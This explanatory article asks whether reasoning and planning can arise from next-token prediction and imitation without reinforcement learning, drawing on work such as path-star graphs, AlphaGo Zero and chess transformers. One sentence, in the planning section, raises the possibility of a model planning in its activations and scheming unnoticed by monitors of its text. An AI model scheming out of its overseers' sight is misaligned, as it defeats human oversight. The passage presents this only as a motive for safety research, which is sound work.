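# Can reasoning and planning emerge from prediction and imitation without reinforcement learning?

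## Prediction, imitation and selection: what each teaches a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly written by people, adjusting the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They call this stage pretraining and the resulting network a base model. A base model generates text by drawing a token from its predictions, adding it to the text and predicting again. It can produce essays, programs and solutions to mathematical problems this way.

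Most models then go through further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a review quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as the major new training stage of 2025. He wrote that models trained this way spontaneously learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies.

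This sequence of stages leaves it unclear where a model's reasoning comes from. A base model may already learn to reason from the worked solutions and arguments in its training text, with reinforcement learning only making that reasoning more dependable. Or prediction may produce only fluent imitations of reasoning, with actual reasoning appearing once training rewards success. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), lists evidence for both views. In some experiments, RLVR raised the success rate of a single attempt without widening the range of problems a model could solve. In others, models produced solutions after RLVR that the base model never had.

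### One sum under three objectives

Take the sum 3 + 4 × 5. The answer is 23, and the usual mistake is 35, from adding before multiplying.

Next-token prediction minimises this loss:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that the tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses, the network outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to one, and training raises the probability of the actual next token. Suppose a web page contains "3 + 4 × 5 = 23", and the model gives 23 a probability of 0.2 and 35 a probability of 0.6. The loss on that token is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. If the model gave 23 a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. The update adjusts the network to make 23 slightly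 more probable. On a page where a pupil wrote 35, the same procedure makes 35 more probable. The model comes to favour correct arithmetic only when it is more common in the text, or when something earlier on the page, such as the heading "answer key", makes it more likely there.

The page gives the answer without the working, so a model imitating it has to reach 23 with no intermediate steps to copy. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) makes the general point with a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Writing the list only takes multiplication, but predicting it perfectly would require factoring each product. The loss can therefore reward more computation than the writer of the text did, which is one reason to take seriously the idea that prediction alone could produce reasoning.

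Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, applies the same loss to demonstrations of how to do a task. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines SFT as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. A demonstration for the sum might be "4 × 5 = 20, and 3 + 20 = 23". The model has to predict the tokens of both the multiplication and the addition, so it gets a signal on each step, but none on how its own attempts would turn out.

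Reinforcement learning supplies that signal. Its aim is to maximise the expected reward of what the model writes, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the network:

∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

In this formula x is the problem, y is an attempt that the model itself wrote, R(y) is its reward, and E is the average over many attempts. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe the procedure as guess-and-check: the model guesses, a reward function evaluates the guesses, and training applies the next-token loss to them with a weight that depends on the reward. Practical versions subtract the average reward first, so that an attempt counts by how much better it did than the average. The difference is its advantage. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the sum, and a checker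 gives 1 point for a final answer of 23:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 23 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 × 5 = 20, 3 + 20 = 23 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 × 5 = 20, 3 + 20 = 24 | 0 | −0.5 |

Training now raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the two failures. This is crude, because the correct multiplication in the last attempt becomes less likely along with the wrong addition, and a bare 23, possibly a guess, gets as much credit as the worked solution. Over many problems these errors tend to average out, since correct multiplications appear more often in attempts that succeed. But if all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so this kind of reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes gets the answer right.

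Reinforcement learning also extracts little information from each attempt. Predicting a page of text gives a training signal at every token, whereas a long solution gets a single reward at its end. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that prediction provides orders of magnitude more information per hour of computing. One of his readers objected that some bits matter far more than others, because general reasoning habits might take very little information to specify and still change everything the model does. The objection seems right, so counting bits cannot settle which kind of training the reasoning comes from.

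### How much selection each method contains

The formulas for imitation and reinforcement learning are more similar than their names suggest. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the policy gradient becomes SFT if the data is fixed in advance and every advantage is set to 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a single expression to cover SFT, several ways of filtering a model's own answers, and reinforcement learning. In that expression, training raises or lowers the probability of each token in the data, and a coefficient sets the size and direction of the change. The methods differ in where the data comes from, what scores it, and how the score becomes a coefficient.

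The table orders the methods by how much selection they contain, from least to most. Selection-based learning is any training that generates candidates, scores their outcomes and keeps or strengthens the better ones. A trace is a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer.

| Training data | Who writes it | What selects it | What becomes of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
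| Human text | People of all abilities | Nothing in the training itself | They stay in the data |
| Expert demonstrations | Skilled people | The developers' choice of experts and answers | Developers try to leave them out |
| Traces from a reasoning model | Another model | That model's own reinforcement learning, often with a check of the answers | Few reach the data |
| Filtered samples | The model itself, before the new round of training | A check of each answer | Developers discard them |
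| On-policy reinforcement learning | The model as it currently stands | A score for each attempt, round after round | Training makes them less likely |

There is some evidence that moving down the table helps. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a model trained on public code from GitHub, which solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt each. After further training on correctly implemented standalone functions, it solved 37.7%. Some of that gain may come from the format, because the test problems also asked for standalone functions. DeepSeek's researchers made a cleaner comparison by training a model of 1.3 billion parameters on filtered answers, which came from the starting model in one run and fresh from the current model in another. The two runs stayed about level early on, when both models gave similar answers,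 but the run with fresh answers later did clearly better. GRPO, an on-policy method that can also make wrong answers less likely, did better still. These DeepSeek results come from one small model on two mathematics benchmarks. The table also does not rank the methods by results, since a small model can gain a great deal by copying a strong one.

Distillation, in which a model learns to copy a strong reasoner, can combine imitation with selection. The student model only predicts tokens and never sees a reward, but the teacher writes as it does partly because reinforcement learning strengthened whatever led it to correct answers. This is inherited selection, meaning selection for success that shaped the training data before the model imitated them. To credit reasoning to imitation alone, one has to ask how much such selection shaped the data.

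The essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?* treats imitation as a shortcut, because a model that mimics people doing useful things picks up their abilities without having to find those abilities itself. On this view, every capability ultimately comes from a search that picks options by their consequences. The essay counts evolution, reinforcement learning and even the gradient descent that trains neural networks as such searches. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly describes the human brain as the product of nested optimisation loops, with evolution as the outermost.

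If inherited selection includes human evolution, then every model of human text has inherited it by definition, because evolution shaped the people who wrote the text. A narrower definition leaves open whether the training data contain good examples of a task because the examples were selected for success at that task, or only because their authors were generally competent. Someone has usually checked a published proof, for example, but probably nobody has tested a forum post about packing for a holiday against an outcome, though its author is competent.

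### Tests that a model can fail

Reasoning here means the ability to solve new problems that take several dependent steps. A correct answer to a simple sum is poor evidence of it, because the sum may well appear in the training text. The problem 318 + 47 × 592 almost certainly does not, so a model that answers 28,142 has at least done something other than look it up. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning more precisely as composing learned steps to solve longer, unseen tasks. The paper places pattern recognition at the other end of a spectrum, so we should expect intermediate cases.

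*Beyond Memorization* (2025) contains a good example of such a test. Its problems use a row of cells that all change at once, each according to a hidden rule about its neighbours. The model sees a short run of states and has to infer the rule, then apply it several times. None of the rules in the test appeared in training. Most of the architectures trained from scratch predicted the next state well, so they had learned to infer unfamiliar rules. But their accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew, which a test of the next step alone would have missed.

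Planning is choosing an early step because of a later one. It requires look-ahead, which means computing something about the later step before taking the earlier one. A language model can look ahead in the text it writes, where a chain of thought may set out a plan and the answer may follow it. It can also look ahead in its activations, the internal numbers the network computes to produce each token.

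It is easy to trust a model's written plan too much. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that reasoning traces look convincingly like a record of a model's thinking, but reports a finding that much of the text can be removed because it isn't useful. A trace is evidence of planning to the extent that changing the plan changes what the model does next.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning, or planning in a model's activations. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context into which the word fits (backward planning). For example, a model that will complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" must write "an" first, and to choose "an" because of the word that follows, it must already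 represent "accountant". Both conditions require causation because finding traces of a future word proves little on its own. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its later outputs are predictable without any planning. Similarly, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", but this isn't planning if it would write "is" next even without that representation.

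*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tests the causal claim by suppressing an internal feature that represents a future word and letting the model continue writing. If the model was planning, the next word changes as well as the later one. Choosing an article to fit the noun that follows is about the smallest plan possible. Hanna and Ameisen care about such planning partly for safety reasons, because a model that could plan at length without writing the plan down might scheme unnoticed by anyone monitoring its text.

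### Counting successes with pass@k

Much of the evidence about reasoning takes the form of a number, pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure over from earlier work on generating code, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones:

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

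C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. Computing 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ from the observed success rate p is simpler, but it gives 0.44 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

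If the true success rate is known, however, the same formula is exact. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at every problem has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others also averages 1% at k = 1, but it stays at 1% however often it tries. So pass@k at large k distinguishes a model that can sometimes solve almost any problem from one that can solve very few.

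Guessing also inflates pass@k. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that picks at random reaches 23% at k = 256. The measure also involves some selection, since Chen and colleagues note that it amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests choose the best of k samples. Their fine-tuned Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the tests to choose from 100 samples, and 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. The samples often included a correct program, but the model's probabilities were a mediocre guide to finding it.

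A low pass@k can mislead in the opposite direction. Byrnes imagines a problem that requires 20 correct steps in a row, and a base model that gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of a complete solution is 1 in 10²⁰, which no feasible amount of sampling would detect. If the chance per step rises to 95%, the model succeeds about 36% of the time. The ability would look new on a benchmark, although the base model could already take each of the steps.

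### Three separate questions

"Can reasoning emerge without reinforcement learning?" therefore runs together several things that could have different answers.

- **Ability.** Can prediction or imitation produce reasoning or planning at all, even rarely? One well-controlled case is enough for a yes. Rare success counts here, provided that guessing and memory cannot explain it.
- **Source.** Can it do so without inherited selection, and do human authors count as a selected source? The answer depends on where the training data came from, which researchers know exactly for a toy problem and hardly at all for a large base model.
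- **Reliability and reach.** Is selection needed to turn an occasional success into a dependable one, or to surpass whoever supplied the data? *Where do you get your capabilities from?* allows that imitation could match top humans across all fields, and somewhat exceed any one of them by combining their skills, but denies that it could produce far-superhuman abilities.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, object to the habit of treating SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. They instead distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one, which doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm. Training with a reward may only bring out what a base model could already do one time in a hundred, while demonstrations may teach a model something it could not do at all.

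## Finding a path in a graph: where next-token training fails to look ahead

A model can predict nearly every token of a text correctly and still go wrong at the few points where the right choice depends on something that comes much later. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces the path-star task, a small problem with exactly one such point.

The task takes place on a graph, a set of numbered nodes with one-way edges between them. Several arms lead out from a start node and never meet. With five arms, the graph might look like this:

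```
17 → 42 →  8 → 63 → 29
17 →  5 → 71 → 36 → 90
17 → 88 → 14 → 52 →  3
17 → 60 → 27 → 95 → 11
17 → 34 → 76 → 49 → 22
```

The model's prompt lists the 20 edges in random order (95→11, 17→34, 14→52 and so on), without this layout. The prompt then gives the start, 17, and a goal, say 3. The correct answer is 17, 88, 14, 52, 3. Each problem has new numbers in a new order, so memorising old answers helps little. A person would probably work backwards from the goal, finding the edge that ends at 3, then the one that ends at 52, then the one that ends at 14, and reach 88 after three lookups.

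In ordinary next-token training, the model always continues from the correct text, even where its own choice would have been wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In the path-star task, it gives most of the answer away:

| Token to predict | Correct answer so far | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 17 | The arm that ends at 3 |
| 14 | 17, 88 | The edge that starts at 88 |
| 52 | 17, 88, 14 | The edge that starts at 14 |
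| 3 | 17, 88, 14, 52 | The edge that starts at 52 |

Only the first choice needs look-ahead. A model that has learned only to look up the next edge predicts the last three tokens perfectly, but for the first it spreads its probability evenly over the five neighbours of 17. Its remaining loss is log₂(5), about 2.3 bits, all from that first token. It gets 80% of the tokens right during training, but when it writes the path itself, it succeeds 20% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his trainer.

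Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of each shape and tested them on graphs of the same shapes. The models were a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a recurrent architecture. All three scored 48–50% with two arms, 19–20% with five and 8–10% with ten, about what guessing would give. To check that the models used the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan began the answer with a random neighbour of the start. The models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

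The model keeps incurring 2.3 bits of loss on every problem without learning to look ahead. The proposed explanation is that partial progress doesn't reduce this loss. The network has to chain three lookups to get from 3 back to 88, and one wrong link gives a wrong first node just as surely as three do. If each link could be any of ten operations, only one of the 1,000 combinations would lower the loss. Predicting nodes 52 and 14 could have trained the links one at a time, but once the shortcut predicts them perfectly, they no longer provide a training signal. This argument assumes that the network must find each link separately. As Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, a network biased toward repeating one operation would have far fewer combinations to try.

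They also trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first node. Its accuracy stayed at chance, at 18.9% on graphs with five arms. So the shortcut doesn't make the first node harder to learn, but it removes the help that the rest of the path could have given in learning it.

This is a different problem from the accumulation of errors during generation, which is the better-known objection. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, even if it began with a good plan. In the path-star task, the error comes at the first step. Given the correct first node, the small transformer rarely went wrong afterwards, even on paths of 40 nodes. A program that checks the output and backtracks could correct errors in carrying out a good plan, but here it would only be choosing among guesses. Ten random attempts at the five-arm problem include the right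 path 89% of the time, without any look-ahead.

### Repairs that use no reward

If teacher forcing removes the need to look ahead, changing the model's training input might restore it. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct answer in the input with a row of identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. With this teacherless training, GPT-2 Large scored 99.0% on five arms and 97.8% on ten. On the five-arm graph, it learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. To output 88 first, it presumably had to compute the rest of the path in its activations, and it learned to do this from prediction alone.

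But teacherless training is hard. GPT-2 Large scored zero on graphs with 20 arms and on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes. The small transformer solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none. Most of the models that failed could not fit the training data.

Reversing the answer worked more reliably. If the model writes 3, 52, 14, 88, 17, it can find each node with a single lookup from the one before. All three models scored at least 96% on graphs with up to ten arms, although only GPT-2 Large succeeded with 20. Reversal removes the need to look ahead, so it doesn't teach the model to do so, and someone has to know in advance which order is easy.

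*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes an objective that doesn't need this knowledge. The probability of a pair of tokens can be written as p(a) · p(b | a) or as p(b) · p(a | b), and next-token training uses only the first. The paper's objective hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trains the model to predict the hidden ones from the rest, so the model is trained on every order. On a star graph where guessing gives 50%, a model trained this way reached 100%. Next-token training scored 50%, and adding reversed copies of the sequences left it at 49%, apparently because training in the easy direction did not carry over to the hard one.

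*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Trelawney, a method that keeps the ordinary next-token loss but changes the training text. It copies part of the later path and inserts it before the first choice, between two special markers, so that an answer might read 17, [52], 88, 14, 52, 3. Half of the training examples had such an insertion. On graphs with five-node paths and 2, 5 or 20 arms, the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B went from guessing to 100% accuracy, even when it wrote the path without an insertion. With two arms of ten nodes, it still guessed when it wrote the path directly, but scored 91% when it first wrote its own insertion. The insertion may work as a partial reversal of the path, since 52 is a single lookup from the goal, 3. That would not explain the improvement in direct answers, where the model seems to have learned to do some of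 the lookups internally.

The table shows the percentage of paths each model got entirely right. The GPT-2 results come from Bachmann and Nagarajan, and the Llama results from Thankaraj and colleagues. Path lengths include the start node, and a dash means no reported result.

| Model and training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 10 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
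| Guessing an arm | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-2 Large, next-token | 48.9 | 19.4 | 3.5 | – | 49.2 |
| GPT-2 Large, teacherless | 99.9 | 99.0 | 0 | 98.8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large, reversed | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 | – | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, next-token | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Trelawney, writing a goal first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, next-token | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50 | – |
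| Llama-3.2-3B, Trelawney, direct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

### Is teacher forcing to blame?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) disputes the original diagnosis. Frydenlund asks why a model can't learn to choose the right arm from the goal node alone, since the goal node is enough to identify it. He trained small models on two million problems for each number of arms from two to five, with 11 runs per setting. No run succeeded in the original setting.

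One obstacle was the way the prompt presents the graph. Decoder-only models, the usual kind of language model, represent each token using only the tokens before it. If the goal comes after the graph, the model has to process the edges before it can tell which of them matter. Frydenlund therefore put the start and goal first, and kept the edges of each arm together and in order. Ordinary next-token training then succeeded in every run, with up to five arms. But this version is much easier, because each arm's first node is always a fixed distance from its last node in the prompt, so the model can find the first node by position without tracing the path. When the edges were shuffled again, every run failed.

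Another obstacle was overfitting. There are so many possible graphs that the same one almost never appears with two different goals, so a model can fit the training answers using accidental features of each graph. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals. With these copies, a model that reads the whole prompt in both directions before answering learned the shuffled task under teacher forcing in one of 11 runs with two arms and three of 11 with three arms. The few successes show that teacher forcing doesn't rule out learning the task, though no run succeeded with four or five arms. No decoder-only model learned the shuffled version, though Frydenlund proved that one could represent a solution. Frydenlund concludes that the problem comes from combining teacher forcing with a decoder-only model, and doubts that it extends far beyond tasks where a model must rebuild a graph from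 shuffled edges.

The Llama-3.2-3B results in the table further weaken the original diagnosis. This ordinary decoder-only model, with plain next-token training, solved the five-node graphs with two and five arms, on which the 1B model did no better than chance. Pretraining may have given it reusable operations, a possibility Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for. It still did no better than chance when there were more arms or longer paths. Where the failure begins therefore depends on the model, and results from GPT-2 are a poor guide to what larger models can learn.

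There is also little evidence that models trained on ordinary writing have the same failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to deduce each resolution from the events before it, and so never learn to plan those events with the resolution in mind, but they didn't test this. Thankaraj and colleagues trained a model on short children's stories with sentences from later in each story inserted earlier. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred this model's stories to an ordinary model's 77% of the time when the researchers specified a goal and the ordinary model had to work from example prompts. It preferred them only 40% of the time when neither model had a goal. The insertions made the stories easier to steer, but there was no sign that they improved the model's own planning.

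### Joining known paths into new ones

In the path-star task, the prompt contains the whole graph. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead trained models on many paths through one fixed graph. The models stored the graph in their weights and then had to find paths between new pairs of nodes.

They showed mathematically how next-token training can teach this. In a simplified one-layer transformer, the score for moving to node k is a sum of two learned numbers:

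score(k) = M[current node, k] + V[target node, k]

Training raises M for edges that appear in the data, and V for nodes that appear on paths to the target. The model therefore tends to choose a node that is adjacent to the current one and led to the target in the training data. The weights of ordinary one-layer transformers showed the same pattern, and these models were highly accurate on graphs of 100 nodes. This is planning in a modest sense, since the target affects the first step, and it comes from next-token prediction alone.

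These models did not learn to join paths. Suppose the training data contain A → B → C and C → D → E, plus an edge from A to a dead end, X. The path from A to E goes through B, but no training path to E does. So the model has learned nothing that favors B over X as the next step from A to E. Accuracy was usually much lower on pairs that required such joins, even with six layers. In the weights, node pairs connected only by a join looked almost the same as unconnected pairs.

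Wang and colleagues explain this through the loss. For a given target and current node, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each next node followed in the training data. If that combination never occurred, the data don't determine what to predict. A model could still learn the path from A to E through next-token training if the data contained one. Wang and colleagues suggest training on paths that cover more of these connections, which would require a source of such paths.

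### What exploration adds

Reinforcement learning lets the model produce training paths itself. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a sequel to *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues first trained a one-layer transformer on ten random paths for each of about 20% of the connected pairs in a 100-node graph. They then gave some models more supervised training on the same paths and switched others to policy gradient, where the model generated its own paths for the same pairs and received a reward of 1 for each valid path. On pairs that neither stage had used, more supervised training steadily lowered accuracy, while policy gradient raised it.

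With rewards of 1 and 0, the policy-gradient loss equals the supervised loss on the valid paths the model has just written, so the improvement comes from the new paths. At A, the model might try B by chance and reach E through C and D. The checker accepts the path, and training on it teaches the model that B leads to E.

The checker also adds information, because it uses the true graph to identify which of the model's invented steps are real. The supervised models didn't get this information, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of more checked data. The paper's own equivalence implies that supervised training on a regularly refreshed set of valid samples should give much the same result. That would still be selection-based learning, but with an ordinary prediction loss.

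A drawback of policy gradient is that the model gradually stops using alternative paths. Suppose two routes to a target are equally good and the model takes each half the time. Every attempt succeeds and receives a reward of 1. If the next few samples happen to take the first route, training makes that route more likely, so it comes up more often. The updates favour neither route on average, but nothing restores the even split, so random drift eventually carries the model to one of them. Wang and colleagues prove that, once the model has ruled out invalid steps, its expected distance from an even split never falls. In their experiment, the model ended up with a single path per pair, and as its variety disappeared, further training lowered its accuracy on new pairs. Researchers have reported similar losses of diversity in large reasoning models.

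The proof relies on giving every valid path a positive weight. Practical versions that subtract the average reward make no update when every attempt succeeds, so this drift should stop then, although the model could lose variety earlier. Another remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which in the experiments preserved more variety but lowered accuracy on the training pairs.

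Q-learning, which trains the model to estimate how much reward will follow each possible step, kept producing varied paths and did clearly better than policy gradient on new pairs. Reaching E from D earns 1, so moving to D is also worth 1, and so are the earlier moves to C and B. The estimates can connect A to E even if the model has never written the complete path. Equally good steps end up with equal values, so training doesn't push the model to drop any of them. But this worked only with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each step along a nonexistent edge. When the only reward was for a valid complete path, accuracy fell to nearly zero, even on the training pairs.

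### Prediction or the way of training it

The path-star results are evidence against one way of training a predictor, not against prediction in general. The fixes that worked use the same graphs and correct paths as the training that failed, and none of them scores the model's own attempts. Inherited selection doesn't explain their success either, because a program generated the graphs along with paths that were correct by construction.

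A reward might not even help with the original task. Each problem has only one correct path, which the training data already contain. The equivalence in the 2025 paper implies that rewarding the model's successful attempts would amount to training on the same answers again. This is an inference from the formula, and an experiment could prove it wrong. Reward could help if the model were free to write before answering, because the model might occasionally trace the path backwards from the goal, and training would then make it do so more often.

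The fixed graph is a better argument for reinforcement learning, because its training data lack the paths the model needs. Someone who already knew the graph could write those paths out, and the model could then learn from them through next-token training. Without such a person, the model has to try new paths and something has to check them.

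## Chess, Go and Sokoban: imitated play against self-play

Training data for both imitation and self-play is easy to get for board games. People have recorded millions of games that a model can imitate, and the rules determine who won any new game, so a model that explores can always check its result. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, compares the two methods directly. The researchers trained one network to predict the moves of human players and another with the same architecture, AlphaGo Zero, only on games it played against itself.

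After three days, the network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of the moves in a collection of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0%. A larger AlphaGo Zero reached only 51.3% after 40 days. But AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player, and it beat the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting from random moves. Both networks guided similar search programs in these games, so the use of search doesn't explain the difference.

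### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a value v, its estimate of who will win. A program called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. At every step, the search picks the move a with the highest score:

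score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P(a), but it shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so Q(a) gradually outweighs the network's initial probability.

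Suppose the network gives move A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, but the search discovers that A loses a group of stones a few moves later. The search might end up trying A 400 times, B 1,000 times and C 200 times. Training then shifts the network's probabilities toward these shares, which are 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%. It also shifts v toward z, the actual result of the game, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss is:

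loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a)

Here π(a) is the share the search gives to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gives it. The second part is the loss used in next-token prediction, with the search's choices in place of the next token. Silver and colleagues used the same formula for the human-trained network, but set π to 1 for the move the person had played and gave the first part much less weight.

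AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own network aided by a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually plays much better than the network alone. Selection happens in the search, which favors moves with better estimated consequences, and through the results of finished games. Networks were also selected, because a new one had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training games.

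### Why the better predictor lost

A score for predicting human moves counts every disagreement equally. A move that differs from the professional's but is just as good counts as an error, and so does a blunder that loses the game. A network can therefore agree with professionals more often and still play worse. AlphaGo Zero eventually favored some corner sequences that were new to Go, and each of these choices would lower its score for predicting human moves.

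The human-trained network was also at a disadvantage because it learned from amateur games on the KGS server. It would have learned some of the amateurs' mistakes along with their good moves, and a network trained on professional games might have played better. The human-trained network may also have been worse at judging positions, which is very important in a search. In the paper's table, its mean squared error in predicting the winners of professional games is 0.207, against 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero, but according to the main text, the human-trained network did better on this measure.

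A program that combined the two methods also lost to one trained by self-play alone. AlphaGo Master started from human games and then trained by self-play. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, but lost to the larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed input features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human data.

Even the 40-day network depended heavily on search. Its Elo rating was 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Repeated training on the search's output had given the network only part of the search's strength.

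### Copying a chess engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can learn. The engine was Stockfish 16, a leading program that examines many possible continuations before it moves. The positions came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, but the training labels came from Stockfish rather than from the players' moves. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. Producing the 15.3 billion labels would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days.

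A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates. It takes a position and a move, and predicts which of 128 ranges the winning chance falls into. To play, it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a complete sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorization cannot explain the result.

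Against programs, the same network was rated only 2299, while the Stockfish setup that had labelled its data was rated 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network may rate lower against programs than against people. People resign lost games that programs play on, the ratings of people and programs are poorly matched, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

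The network has particular trouble finishing won games. Every forced checkmate is labeled 100%, so the labels don't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five, and the network may keep switching between plans. To deal with this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play Stockfish's choice among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish agreed. Search therefore contributed to the rating of 2895, but only in positions that were already overwhelmingly won. The network's input also leaves out earlier positions, so the program needed a separate check to avoid draws by repetition.

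The table gives results from a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran between several systems. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), applies AlphaGo Zero's approach to other games. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same ideas. A policy network outputs move probabilities, and a value network rates the position after each legal move.

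| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish labels | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6 |
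| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |

The systems differ in their inputs, size and training data, so the table can't show which kind of training is better. It does show that a network trained only by supervised learning can play about as well as one from a self-play project when neither searches. Leela's developers have since improved their networks, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one, BT4, that plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone.

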